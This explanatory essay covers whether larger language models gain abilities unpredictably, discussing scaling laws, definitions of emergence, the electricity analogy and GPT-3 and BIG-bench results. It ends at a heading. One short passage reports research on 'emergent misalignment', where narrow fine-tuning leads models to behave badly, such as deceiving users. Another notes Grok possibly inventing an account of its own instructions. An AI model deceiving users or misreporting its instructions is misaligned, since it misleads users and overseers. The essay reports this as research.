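# Do larger AI models gain new abilities unpredictably? The electricity comparison and the evidence on scale

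## What does it mean to say that an ability appears with scale?

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computing power. Some researchers have reported that bigger models can do things that smaller ones fail at almost completely, such as adding three-digit numbers. They call these "emergent abilities". Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether such abilities really appear suddenly and whether anyone could have predicted them. This matters because a developer who can't tell what the next model will be able to do will struggle to prepare safeguards for it.

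### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a neural network, essentially a very long chain of multiplications and additions. Its adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random. During training, the network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how to adjust each parameter to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens, without anyone entering facts or rules of grammar by hand.

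Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that this takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a rule of thumb for it. When the network reads a token, each parameter costs about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find the nudges costs about twice as much again, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is therefore

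C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the rule came within about 10 percent of an itemised count. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23, while two more detailed counts came to 5.8 and 6.3 × 10^23. Errors of that size hardly matter when comparing models whose compute differs by factors of ten or a thousand.

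Gopher and Chinchilla also show why "bigger" is ambiguous. They used about the same training compute, but Gopher has four times as many parameters, while Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text. Meta's Llama 3 70B has as many parameters as Chinchilla, but Meta reportedly trained it on 15 trillion tokens (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024). By the same rule, that comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly eleven times as much compute as Chinchilla. Below, "scale" means training compute, parameters and data together. When a point concerns only one of them, that one is named.

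### Loss and scaling laws

Developers track training with a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30 and one hundredth gives 4.61. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text.

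Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss falls along a power law. A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor too. For training compute, spent in the best way they could find, they fitted

L ∝ 1 / C^0.050

A tenfold rise in compute thus multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which is a fall of about 11 percent. The next tenfold rise cuts the remaining loss by another 11 percent. Doubling compute cuts the loss by about 3 percent. Kaplan and colleagues reported that the relation held over eight orders of magnitude in compute.

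Their formula would let the loss sink towards zero, which they knew to be impossible, since no reader can predict every next word with certainty. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models, put a floor into theirs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself. The middle term is the penalty for having finitely many parameters, and the last term is the penalty for limited training data. With Chinchilla's numbers, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. If compute rises tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of 3.16. The two penalties then shrink to 0.06 and 0.12, and the loss drops to about 1.86. This drop is about 4 percent of the total loss, but almost 30 percent of the part that training can remove. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model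 gives to the correct next token rises by about one percentage point, from 14.4 percent to 15.5 percent.

The two teams also disagreed about how to use more compute. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference partly to how the earlier team had set the learning rate during its training runs. A scaling law is a curve fitted to experiments, so its constants can change when somebody runs better ones. But both teams found a smooth curve, which a developer can use to estimate a model's loss before training it.

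### Why the loss does not tell what a model can do

Neither formula has a term for addition, translation or programming. The loss is an average over all the text in the test set, and any one skill affects only a small part of that text. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 10 percent to giving them 99 percent. The model has gone from very poor at sums to nearly perfect, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.000002. That is roughly one thirty-thousandth of the drop from a tenfold increase in compute, and too small to see on a graph of the loss.

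Two models can have the same loss and differ in what they can do. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained existing models further on text in a new language, with or without some English mixed in. Including English made no difference to how well the models predicted text in the new language, but it made a large difference to whether they could carry out tasks in that language. This is a harder case for loss as a guide to ability than a plain increase in scale, because the mix of training text changed. Lower loss does not guarantee improvement on every task either. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and beat it by an average of 7.6 percentage points on exam questions in 57 subjects, but it did worse in four of them, including college mathematics and formal logic.

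*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, set out this contrast most plainly. They argued that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. A lower loss goes along with better average results across many tasks, and they thought this was why companies felt safe spending so much on larger models. But they argued that results on any single task are harder to predict than the average, just as the weather on a given day is harder to predict than the average for the season.

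They drew three examples from published results. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent. On the 57-subject exam, where guessing earns 25 percent, the smaller versions of Gopher scored under 30 percent and the full model scored 60 percent. In a family of Google models that write short computer programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 percent when the number of parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion. That share had changed very little over the previous hundredfold increase in parameters.

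The addition result shows a large improvement, but it includes no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell how steeply performance rose in that range. The programming result is better evidence that performance starts to rise faster at some scale, because it covers a much smaller increase in model size. Even so, the model still fails 87 percent of the time, so it has hardly acquired a new skill.

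Ganguli and colleagues also described a kind of surprise unrelated to scaling curves. A language model accepts any input, so an ability can go unnoticed in a finished model until someone happens to ask for it. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss anything. The model still had its other abilities, and the surprise did not come from a failed forecast based on smaller models. Failing to predict an ability before training and failing to notice it afterwards call for different remedies, but people who call a model's abilities "unpredictable" often do not say which they mean.

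### The definition and the three claims inside it

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey written mostly at Google. They call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Their general idea, that a change in quantity can bring a change in quality, comes from a line of thought that goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different".

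"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also describes how an emergent ability looks on a graph of performance against scale. Performance stays near random up to some threshold, then rises to well above random. The paper compares this to a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's behaviour as some quantity varies continuously, as when water freezes. It also says that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, and it introduces this claim with "thus", as a consequence of the definition.

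An explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out that Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though readers generally take both to be central to the paper. CSET gives the example of professional basketball players, who have abilities they lacked at the age of five and gained them through many small improvements. Those abilities would count as emergent by the letter of the definition, but Wei and colleagues plainly did not want to count gradual gains.

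So the word combines three separate claims. Novelty means that smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it. Sharpness means that the ability appears over a narrow range of scale. Unpredictability means that nobody could have forecast it from what was known before the larger model existed. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false, as an invented example with one test for each claim shows. Suppose a company trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and gives them all three tests. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score zero.

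| Training compute (FLOP) | Solving riddles | Translating recipes | Explaining jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 10^21 | 20 | 41 | 68 |
| 10^22 | 40 | 42 | 74 |
| 10^23 | 60 | 85 | 67 |
| 10^24 | 80 | 86 | 59 |

Riddle-solving is novel, but its appearance is neither sudden nor unpredictable. The smallest model cannot do it at all and the largest does it well. The score rises by the same amount at every step, so anyone could have predicted the last two scores by extending a straight line through the first three.

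Recipe translation has only sharpness. Nearly all of the gain comes in a single step, but even the smallest model scores 40 percent, so the ability is not new. The leap is also no surprise if we add that the company had already tested translation into four other languages, seen the same leap at the same amount of compute each time, and written down its forecast before training the fourth model.

The joke results show unpredictability without a sudden gain in ability. Every model can explain more than half of the jokes, and the score never changes by more than eight points from one model to the next. But the trend across the first three models was upward, nobody had any reason to expect it to reverse, and the largest model scored slightly lower than the smallest.

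Which claim matters depends on what one is worried about. A company that tests each new model for dangerous abilities can handle a new ability that builds up slowly, because it will see a weak version in testing before a strong one. If the ability rises sharply, the company loses that warning, but it can still prepare if the rise is predictable. If the rise is also unpredictable, so that all three claims hold, a dangerous ability could appear in a finished model with nobody prepared for it. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others, though people in this debate often treat it as if it were.

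Whether an ability counts as new depends on how researchers built and tested the models. Wei and colleagues said that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability, and that better training data might bring it out in a smaller model. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) went further in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, arguing that if researchers can get the same behaviour from a small model by other means, it is doubtful whether the definition identifies anything about size. A claim that an ability is "absent from smaller models" therefore needs to specify the models, their training and the test.

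### Two other uses of the word

People also call an ability emergent when they only mean that nobody programmed it. In that sense, as CSET notes, everything a neural network can do is emergent, even in the smallest model, because engineers write the training procedure and the skills come out of it. This use involves no comparison between sizes. It is easily confused with the much stronger claim that a model learned something its training data did not contain. Rogers and Luccioni objected that nobody had shown this for any language model, since it would require searching the training text for everything that might have taught the skill, and researchers had no method for that. They gave the example of ChatGPT producing plausible-looking chess moves, which is to be expected because its training text, drawn from the web, includes many records of chess games. Wei and colleagues themselves come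 close to mixing the two senses when they add that emergent tasks are also unpredictable because the training does not explicitly include them.

"Emergent misalignment" is a different phenomenon. Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend and would not want, such as deceiving its users. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that tuning a model on narrow material can produce broad misalignment that carries over to other settings. "Emergent" here refers to bad behaviour that appears well outside the subject of the extra training. A researcher could observe this effect by comparing the same model before and after tuning, without training a larger one.

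## What does the comparison with electricity show?

People on several sides of the argument about AI compare it with electricity, mostly to discuss how widely AI will spread or how governments should treat it. The comparison can also serve as an argument about scale. More current makes a lamp brighter without turning it into a computer, so perhaps more training compute only gives more of what a model already does. If that argument worked, no experiment would be needed to rule out novelty, the claim that larger models have abilities that smaller ones lack.

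### Electricity and the spread of AI

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI teams at Google and Baidu, popularised the slogan "AI is the new electricity" around 2017. He meant that AI was about to change nearly every industry, as electricity had a century earlier. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, had similarly predicted in 2014 that companies would add AI to the things earlier inventors had electrified. Both men were predicting that many industries would use AI, which could happen whether its abilities grow slowly or arrive in jumps. Ng discussed gradual progress separately in a later letter.

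In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Maas (2023) collected 55 analogies for AI and noted what each one brings to policymakers' attention. He grouped "the new electricity" with fire and the internal combustion engine, and under it he listed wide usefulness, effects across industries, and consequences for workers and inequality. He also listed "increasing returns to scale", which in economics means that output grows faster than the inputs to production and does not refer to the scale of a neural network.

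Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the comparison to argue that governments have no real choice. On 2 September 2026 he told a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina that going without AI would be about as bad an idea as going without electricity had been "back 100 plus years ago", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Tech Executives Sing Praises Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He had first admitted that he was biased and was defending his own business, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que usar la IA "no es negociable"* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most developers train on, told the ministers that AI was infrastructure like water, roads and electricity, according to CNA's *Tech bosses press G20 to build data centers, but split on risk*. Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* described the meeting as an attempt to talk governments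 out of strict regulation.

Altman's claim was about what people lose by refusing something useful. A minister could fully accept it and still expect the next model to be only slightly better than the last.

### AI as a "normal" technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a more sober lesson from electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, even though both transformed society. They call AI normal in the sense that people can and should keep control of it as a tool, and they reject the idea that AI is a separate species that may become superintelligent. They expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades.

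Their reason is that before a new method changes the economy, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to decide to use the product and learn how, and organisations have to change the way they work. In a 2025 talk at the World Bank, Narayanan illustrated this last step with the electrification of factories. Many factory owners began by replacing their steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The bigger gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory floor. An IMF (2025) article likewise attributes the delay to the work of reorganising production, and adds that steam power raised productivity noticeably only after 1830. Narayanan thought AI was at an early point in the same process. He cited figures suggesting that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working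 hours.

This argument would still hold after a sudden jump in what models can do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Some readers had apparently been persuaded of their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange, because neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their position.

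Slow adoption is less reassuring when the ability is dangerous. A group of hackers can use a new model on the day it comes out, without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

In *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), published in the British magazine Prospect, Ethan Zuckerman sympathised with the essay but objected to the word "normal" because it suggests that AI behaves in understandable ways, as earlier technologies did. His main example was Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For about 24 hours in May 2025, Grok answered most questions, even ones about the weather, with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci traced this to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer sends with each user's question. She suspected that an engineer had mistakenly applied an instruction about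 South Africa to everything. But much of her evidence came from Grok's account of its instructions, and Zuckerman pointed out that Grok might have made that up.

The Grok episode supports his complaint about the word, but it is weak evidence about scale. The failure apparently came from an instruction given to a finished model, and it appeared without anyone training a larger one.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the word "normal" for a different reason. Earlier machines replaced muscle power and left the thinking to people. The post's author thinks "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over much of the thinking too, even over several decades.

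Narayanan and Kapoor conceded part of this. In their guide they wrote that normal does not mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They acknowledged that the harm some people suffered from flattering chatbots had surprised most observers. They called such social effects "emergent", meaning that the effects come from how people and technology interact. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and said this was more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

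They think technical progress is easier to forecast than its social effects, but they don't base this view on electricity. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who disagrees with them about the future of AI. His 2021 predictions proved very accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about society. They chose this single example after seeing how his predictions turned out. In their original essay, they also say it would have been futile to try to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

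### The argument from the lamp

The sceptical argument about scale goes like this:

1. Training compute is to a language model what current is to a lamp.
2. More current makes a lamp brighter, but it never gives the lamp a new function.
3. So more training compute makes a model better at what it already does, but it never gives the model a new ability.

This argument is a reconstruction. No well-known critic seems to have published it in this form, though several people have said similar things.

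Kalyaev, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told a conference that computers are becoming faster rather than smarter, according to Ferra.ru's *Академик РАН*. He gave the example of a chess program, which examines millions of positions a second and looks dozens of moves ahead. No grandmaster can do this, but Kalyaev calls it computing power rather than intelligence. He also credits most of AI's achievements to growth in computing power, so he accepts that more computing power lets machines achieve more, but objects to calling the result intelligence. Whatever we call it, a faster computer can let a chess program beat someone who used to win against it.

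Mike Brock goes further and denies that intelligence comes in amounts at all. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), he argues that people in the industry have never justified that assumption. Altman talked this way at the G20 meeting, where he asked the audience to treat the number of tokens people use as shorthand for an "amount of intelligence", Infobae reports. If Brock is right, that shorthand makes no sense. But his objection doesn't support the lamp argument, which also depends on ability being a quantity, like brightness. It also doesn't count against the claim that larger models gain new abilities, because we can test whether a model adds three-digit numbers correctly without measuring its intelligence.

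Early aviation is a better example for the sceptic. In 1903 the Wright brothers flew and Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, did not, although he had 50,000 dollars of government money and an engine four times as powerful as theirs. Extra engine power could not save an aircraft with the wrong design. Gautam Mukunda uses this story in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, to argue that intelligence alone will not bring unlimited progress. However, Mukunda thinks the Wrights succeeded because they constantly corrected their mistakes, and that AI has done best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where feedback is quick and clear. This counts against the lamp argument, because training a neural network consists of making corrections.

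### What training compute changes

Training uses compute to change the model itself, whereas current leaves a lamp much as it was, at least until the filament wears out. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters, so the model is a slightly different device afterward.

Changing a single parameter can give a unit a different function. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each of which is either 0 or 1. It multiplies both inputs by a number w, adds the results and switches on if the total is more than 1. If w is 0.4, the total never gets above 0.8, so the unit never switches on. If w is 0.6, it switches on only when both inputs are 1. If w is 1.1, it switches on when at least one input is 1. The unit does the same amount of arithmetic in all three cases and uses no more electricity.

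Larger models also have more parameters, which makes them different devices before training starts. Suppose we want our unit to switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and we let it use a separate number for each input. For the unit to respond to either input alone, each number has to be more than 1. But then the two numbers add up to more than 2, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1, and no amount of training will let a single unit learn this task.

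Three units can detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first switches on when at least one input is 1, and the second switches on when both are. The third multiplies the first unit's output by 1.5, subtracts the second unit's output, and switches on if the result is more than 1. The result is 1.5 when exactly one input is 1, and 0.5 when both are.

So adding more parts of the same kind can make a new function possible, and in this case we can prove it. The proof does not apply to language models, which have billions of parameters, so we cannot use it to show that writing a working computer program requires a model of a certain size.

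The lamp is a better match for a finished model. When someone uses ChatGPT, its parameters stay fixed. Twice the computing power can serve twice as many users, just as twice the electricity can light twice as many lamps. Altman's figures at the G20 meeting were about this kind of use. According to Infobae, he said, speaking from memory, that the heaviest user of AI used about 100,000 tokens a month in early 2020 and hundreds of billions a month by mid-2026. Like an electricity company's sales in kilowatt-hours, these figures measure demand, and they can't be used to predict what a larger model will be able to do.

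The comparison with electricity isn't exact, even for a finished model. Leaving a lamp on for longer only gives more light, but a model that is allowed to write out a long chain of working before it answers may solve problems that it gets wrong when it answers at once. Marcus, in *A new AI scaling law shell game*, lists this extra working as one of three kinds of scaling the industry now talks about, along with longer training and longer post-training (the training that follows the initial next-token stage).

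### Who does the inventing?

A sceptic could drop the lamp example and argue from the history of electricity instead. The telephone and the computer exist because inventors built machines that used electric current in new ways, not because power stations generated more of it. If AI is similar, new abilities should come from new inventions rather than more compute.

People invent much of AI too. Researchers designed the network and the training procedure, and developers choose the training text. But they don't build separate parts for translating and adding, because both skills come from the same training. For electricity to work the same way, a power company would have to use some of its current to rewire its customers' appliances, and keep the changes that made them work better.

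An ability can be new in a larger model even if people had it first. If a developer trains a small model and a large one on the same text and only the large one learns to add, the ability is new because the small model lacks it. The sceptic can reply that the people who wrote the text had already worked out how to add and translate, and that the model absorbed their methods. This may be true of many abilities, but it is a claim about where they come from.

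Invention and quantity can also depend on each other. The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that computers could translate by statistical methods, but IBM researchers did not publish their first statistical translation model until 1988. Much of what the idea had lacked until then was storage, computing power and data. The researchers trained their model on 2.87 million sentences.

A model does behave like the lamp in one respect. If a developer keeps the number of parameters fixed and spends all the extra compute on more text, the loss improves less and less as it approaches a limit. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model the size of Chinchilla could never get its loss below about 1.77, compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, however much text it trained on. Developers get past that limit by building a larger network, which has no equivalent in turning up a lamp's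 current.

### Sparks and uranium

The second step of the lamp argument fails even for electricity, where more of the same input can produce a new kind of behaviour. Air is normally an insulator. If we raise the voltage across a one-centimetre gap of dry air, almost no current flows until we reach roughly 30,000 volts. At about that point, stray electrons move fast enough to knock other electrons off the molecules they hit. Those electrons do the same, and the air starts to conduct, letting a spark jump the gap.

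Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar point with uranium when he applied Anderson's "More Is Different" to AI. A small piece of uranium can't sustain a nuclear chain reaction, but a large enough amount, packed closely together, can. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei or escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes.

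A small difference in size can therefore have a huge effect. Suppose every 1,000 neutrons in one lump lead to 980 in the next generation. After 500 generations, a starting group of 1,000 has died out. In a slightly larger lump, every 1,000 neutrons might lead to 1,020, and the same starting group would grow to about 20 million in the same time.

The amount of uranium mattered a great deal in practice. According to The Korea Times column, the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost. Another 80 percent went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. But the project also needed the design to turn that material into a bomb.

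Steinhardt also gave an example of a gradual change, the specialisation of work. Nearly everyone in a small population has to find food, but as the population becomes larger and denser, it can gradually support more people who do other jobs. He used "emergence" for any change in kind that comes from a change in quantity, and "phase transition" only for the sudden ones. His distinction is close to the one between novelty and sharpness.

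One example of this kind is enough to refute the general idea behind the lamp argument, but it can't show that language models behave the same way. Lead, unlike uranium, only gets heavier as we pile up more of it. Both kinds of material are common, and we can't tell which kind a language model resembles by collecting more examples from physics.

### What a forecast would need

Maas warns that there are always several analogies for the same technology, and that any of them can leave out an important feature or suggest one that isn't there. The lamp analogy leaves out that training changes the parameters. The uranium analogy suggests a threshold, which language models may or may not have. A metaphor can also change people's minds without giving them any new evidence. In a 2011 study that Maas describes, researchers called crime either a "beast" or a "virus". People who read about a virus put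 more emphasis on policies resembling public health, although most still preferred law and order.

Maas thinks an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems too generous if the purpose is a forecast. Someone who concludes from the lamp that the next model will have no new abilities has made a prediction that may turn out to be false.

Some comparisons with electricity do give reliable predictions. Engineers can use an electric circuit to work out how a weight on a spring will move, because both follow the same equation:

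Spring: m × x″ + c × x′ + k × x = F

Circuit: h × q″ + r × q′ + s × q = v

In the first line, x is the position of the weight, m its mass, c the friction, k the stiffness of the spring and F the outside force. In the second, q is the charge in the circuit, h the inductance (how strongly the circuit resists changes in current), r the resistance, s the inverse of the capacitance and v the voltage. One dash means how fast a quantity changes, and two dashes mean how fast that rate changes. A 2-kilogram weight on a spring with a stiffness of 800 newtons per metre bounces about 3.2 times a second if there is little friction. A circuit with an inductance of 2 and an inverse capacitance of 800, in standard units, oscillates at the same rate if its resistance is low, so an engineer can predict the weight's motion by measuring the circuit.

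Nothing in the lamp argument matches up like this. It isn't clear whether the current stands for training compute alone or for parameters and data as well. Brightness might stand for the loss or for the score on a particular task, and those can behave very differently. Nobody has given an equation that holds for both the lamp and the model.

Scaling laws do at least have equations, but Marcus calls them "empirical generalizations, not physical laws" and expects them to run out eventually. He compares them to the fans' rule that the even-numbered *Star Trek* films are the good ones. That understates their usefulness, since they can forecast a model's loss, but he is right that a pattern nobody can explain can stop holding. We can't tell from the comparison with electricity when that might happen.

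People can understand what causes a threshold and still put it in the wrong place. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that a lump of pure uranium-235 above a certain size would explode. They estimated that size at about 600 grams, but the real figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. They had overestimated how easily neutrons split the nuclei.

Physicists later found the threshold by measuring smaller amounts. They added uranium in steps and measured how many neutrons each starting neutron led to in total, counting itself. If each generation is half the size of the one before, the total is 2. If it is 80 percent of the size, the total is 5, and at 90 percent it is 10. One divided by the total therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.1, and it reaches zero when the reaction sustains itself. Physicists could estimate the threshold before they reached it by plotting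 that number against the amount of uranium. To make the same kind of forecast for a language model, researchers would need a quantity that they can measure in small models and that changes steadily as the models grow. They would also need to know its value when the ability appears.

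## Which abilities were reported to appear suddenly in larger models?

Most of the well-known examples of sudden abilities come from models that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind trained between 2020 and 2022. Those models are now obsolete, and much smaller ones can do many of the same tasks. But the dispute began with their results, and people still argue over the same graphs.

### GPT-3 and its smaller versions

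*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The name usually refers to a model with 175 billion parameters, but the team trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million. They used 300 billion tokens for each, so the larger models had more parameters and more training compute but no more text.

The team relied heavily on few-shot prompting, which means putting solved examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer to give, without changing its parameters. For arithmetic, they generated 2,000 random problems of each type and gave credit only for exactly correct answers.

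With examples in the prompt, the largest model correctly solved all two-digit addition problems, 80 percent of three-digit ones, about 25 percent of four-digit ones and 9 percent of five-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit sums and under 10 percent of every other type of problem.

The largest model probably didn't score 80 percent by memorising the answers. The team searched its training text for the three-digit problems in the test and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it could have missed some, but it would have had to miss nearly all of them for memorisation to explain the score. The model's mistakes also looked like failed calculations, such as not carrying a 1.

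Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. According to a table in *A survey on GPT-3* (2022), the largest model got only 34 percent of three-digit additions right when the prompt included no examples.

Arithmetic was unusual among the tests. On most of a set of word puzzles, such as anagrams, scores rose fairly smoothly with size. The gains became steeper when the task was to remove stray punctuation from the middle of a word, and the largest model solved about two-thirds of those puzzles. None of the eight models could spell a word backwards. Brown and colleagues also asked people to tell short news articles written by the models from real ones. Readers were right 76 percent of the time with the smallest model, 62 percent with the 2.7-billion-parameter model, 55 percent with the 13-billion-parameter model and 52 percent with the largest, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

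### What Gwern concluded from GPT-3

The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, treated GPT-3 as strong evidence that scale is the main thing AI needs. He had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, but the loss kept falling along the curve that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to smaller models. He was most impressed that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, although nobody had designed it to. He thought simple networks would keep getting more intelligent if developers made them large enough and trained them on enough varied data.

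He also suggested why an ability might appear suddenly. A network can lower its loss quickly by memorising individual sums. But the internet contains too many sums to memorise, so at some point a network that adds will predict the text better than one that recalls memorised answers. Training might then switch abruptly from memorising to adding.

This was a conjecture about what happens inside the network, and test scores alone can't confirm it. GPT-3 scored 9 percent on five-digit addition, which suggests that it had not learned a fully general method. Gwern blamed part of its trouble with arithmetic on how it split numbers into tokens. He found the smoothness of the loss striking but had no way to predict particular abilities from it, and asked, "How do we predict what emerges when?"

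### BIG-bench and its "breakthrough" score

BIG-bench, released in 2022, was an attempt to test models on a much wider range of tasks. Its 204 tasks came from 450 researchers, according to Ornes (2024), in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Its creators wanted a number for how suddenly performance improved on each task, so they lined up the models in a family by size and calculated

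breakthrough score = (highest result − lowest result) / typical step

The typical step is roughly the median size of the change, whether up or down, from one model to the next larger one. The score is negative if the worst result comes from a larger model than the best result.

Suppose six models get 2, 3, 2, 4, 3 and 40 percent on a task. The range is 38 points and the median step is 1 point, so the breakthrough score is 38. If the six models get 2, 10, 17, 25, 32 and 40 percent instead, the range is the same but the median step is 8 points, so the score is 4.75.

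The formula does not account for how far apart the models are in training compute. In the GPT-3 family, each model used roughly two or three times the training compute of the one below it, until the last, which used nearly fourteen times as much. A task on which performance improves steadily can get a high breakthrough score in such a family just because most of the improvement falls in the widest gap.

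The BIG-bench paper found that tasks where performance jumped suddenly as models grew often involved several steps or strict scoring rules. Researchers disagree about whether the scoring rules create these jumps.

### How Wei and colleagues drew their graphs

Wei and colleagues surveyed other researchers' published results rather than training new models. Their main graphs cover five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Each point on a graph is one model. The horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale, so moving the same distance along it always multiplies compute by the same factor. The vertical axis shows the score on a task.

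One reported example is a BIG-bench task called modified arithmetic, which tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Another is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A third is Word in Context, in which the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Task | Family | Largest model near chance | Next model, clearly above chance | Increase in compute |
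|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 13 billion, 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.9 times |
| Modified arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion, 2.3 × 10^22 | 69 billion, 1.2 × 10^23 | 5.2 times |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10^22 | 280 billion, 5.5 × 10^23 | 43 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion, 2.9 × 10^23 | 540 billion, 2.5 × 10^24 | 8.7 times |

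The figures in the last column limit how precisely anyone can say how sudden each improvement was. GPT-3's performance on modified arithmetic began to rise within a doubling of compute, but Gopher's performance on TruthfulQA could have improved suddenly or gradually anywhere within a 43-fold increase.

The two arithmetic rows also show that compute alone did not determine when arithmetic ability appeared. The 29-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 used the same amount of compute, but only GPT-3 scored above chance.

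A model can score "clearly above chance" and still perform very poorly. Wei and colleagues list 13 billion parameters as the size at which three-digit addition emerged in GPT-3, though the model of that size got more than nine out of ten such problems wrong in OpenAI's test. Guessing almost never gives the right answer in arithmetic, so even a score of 8 percent is clearly above chance.

Word in Context is their best example of a failed prediction. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the network's design or its training was the cause, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded without that change, using much the same kind of design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

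### The list of 137 abilities

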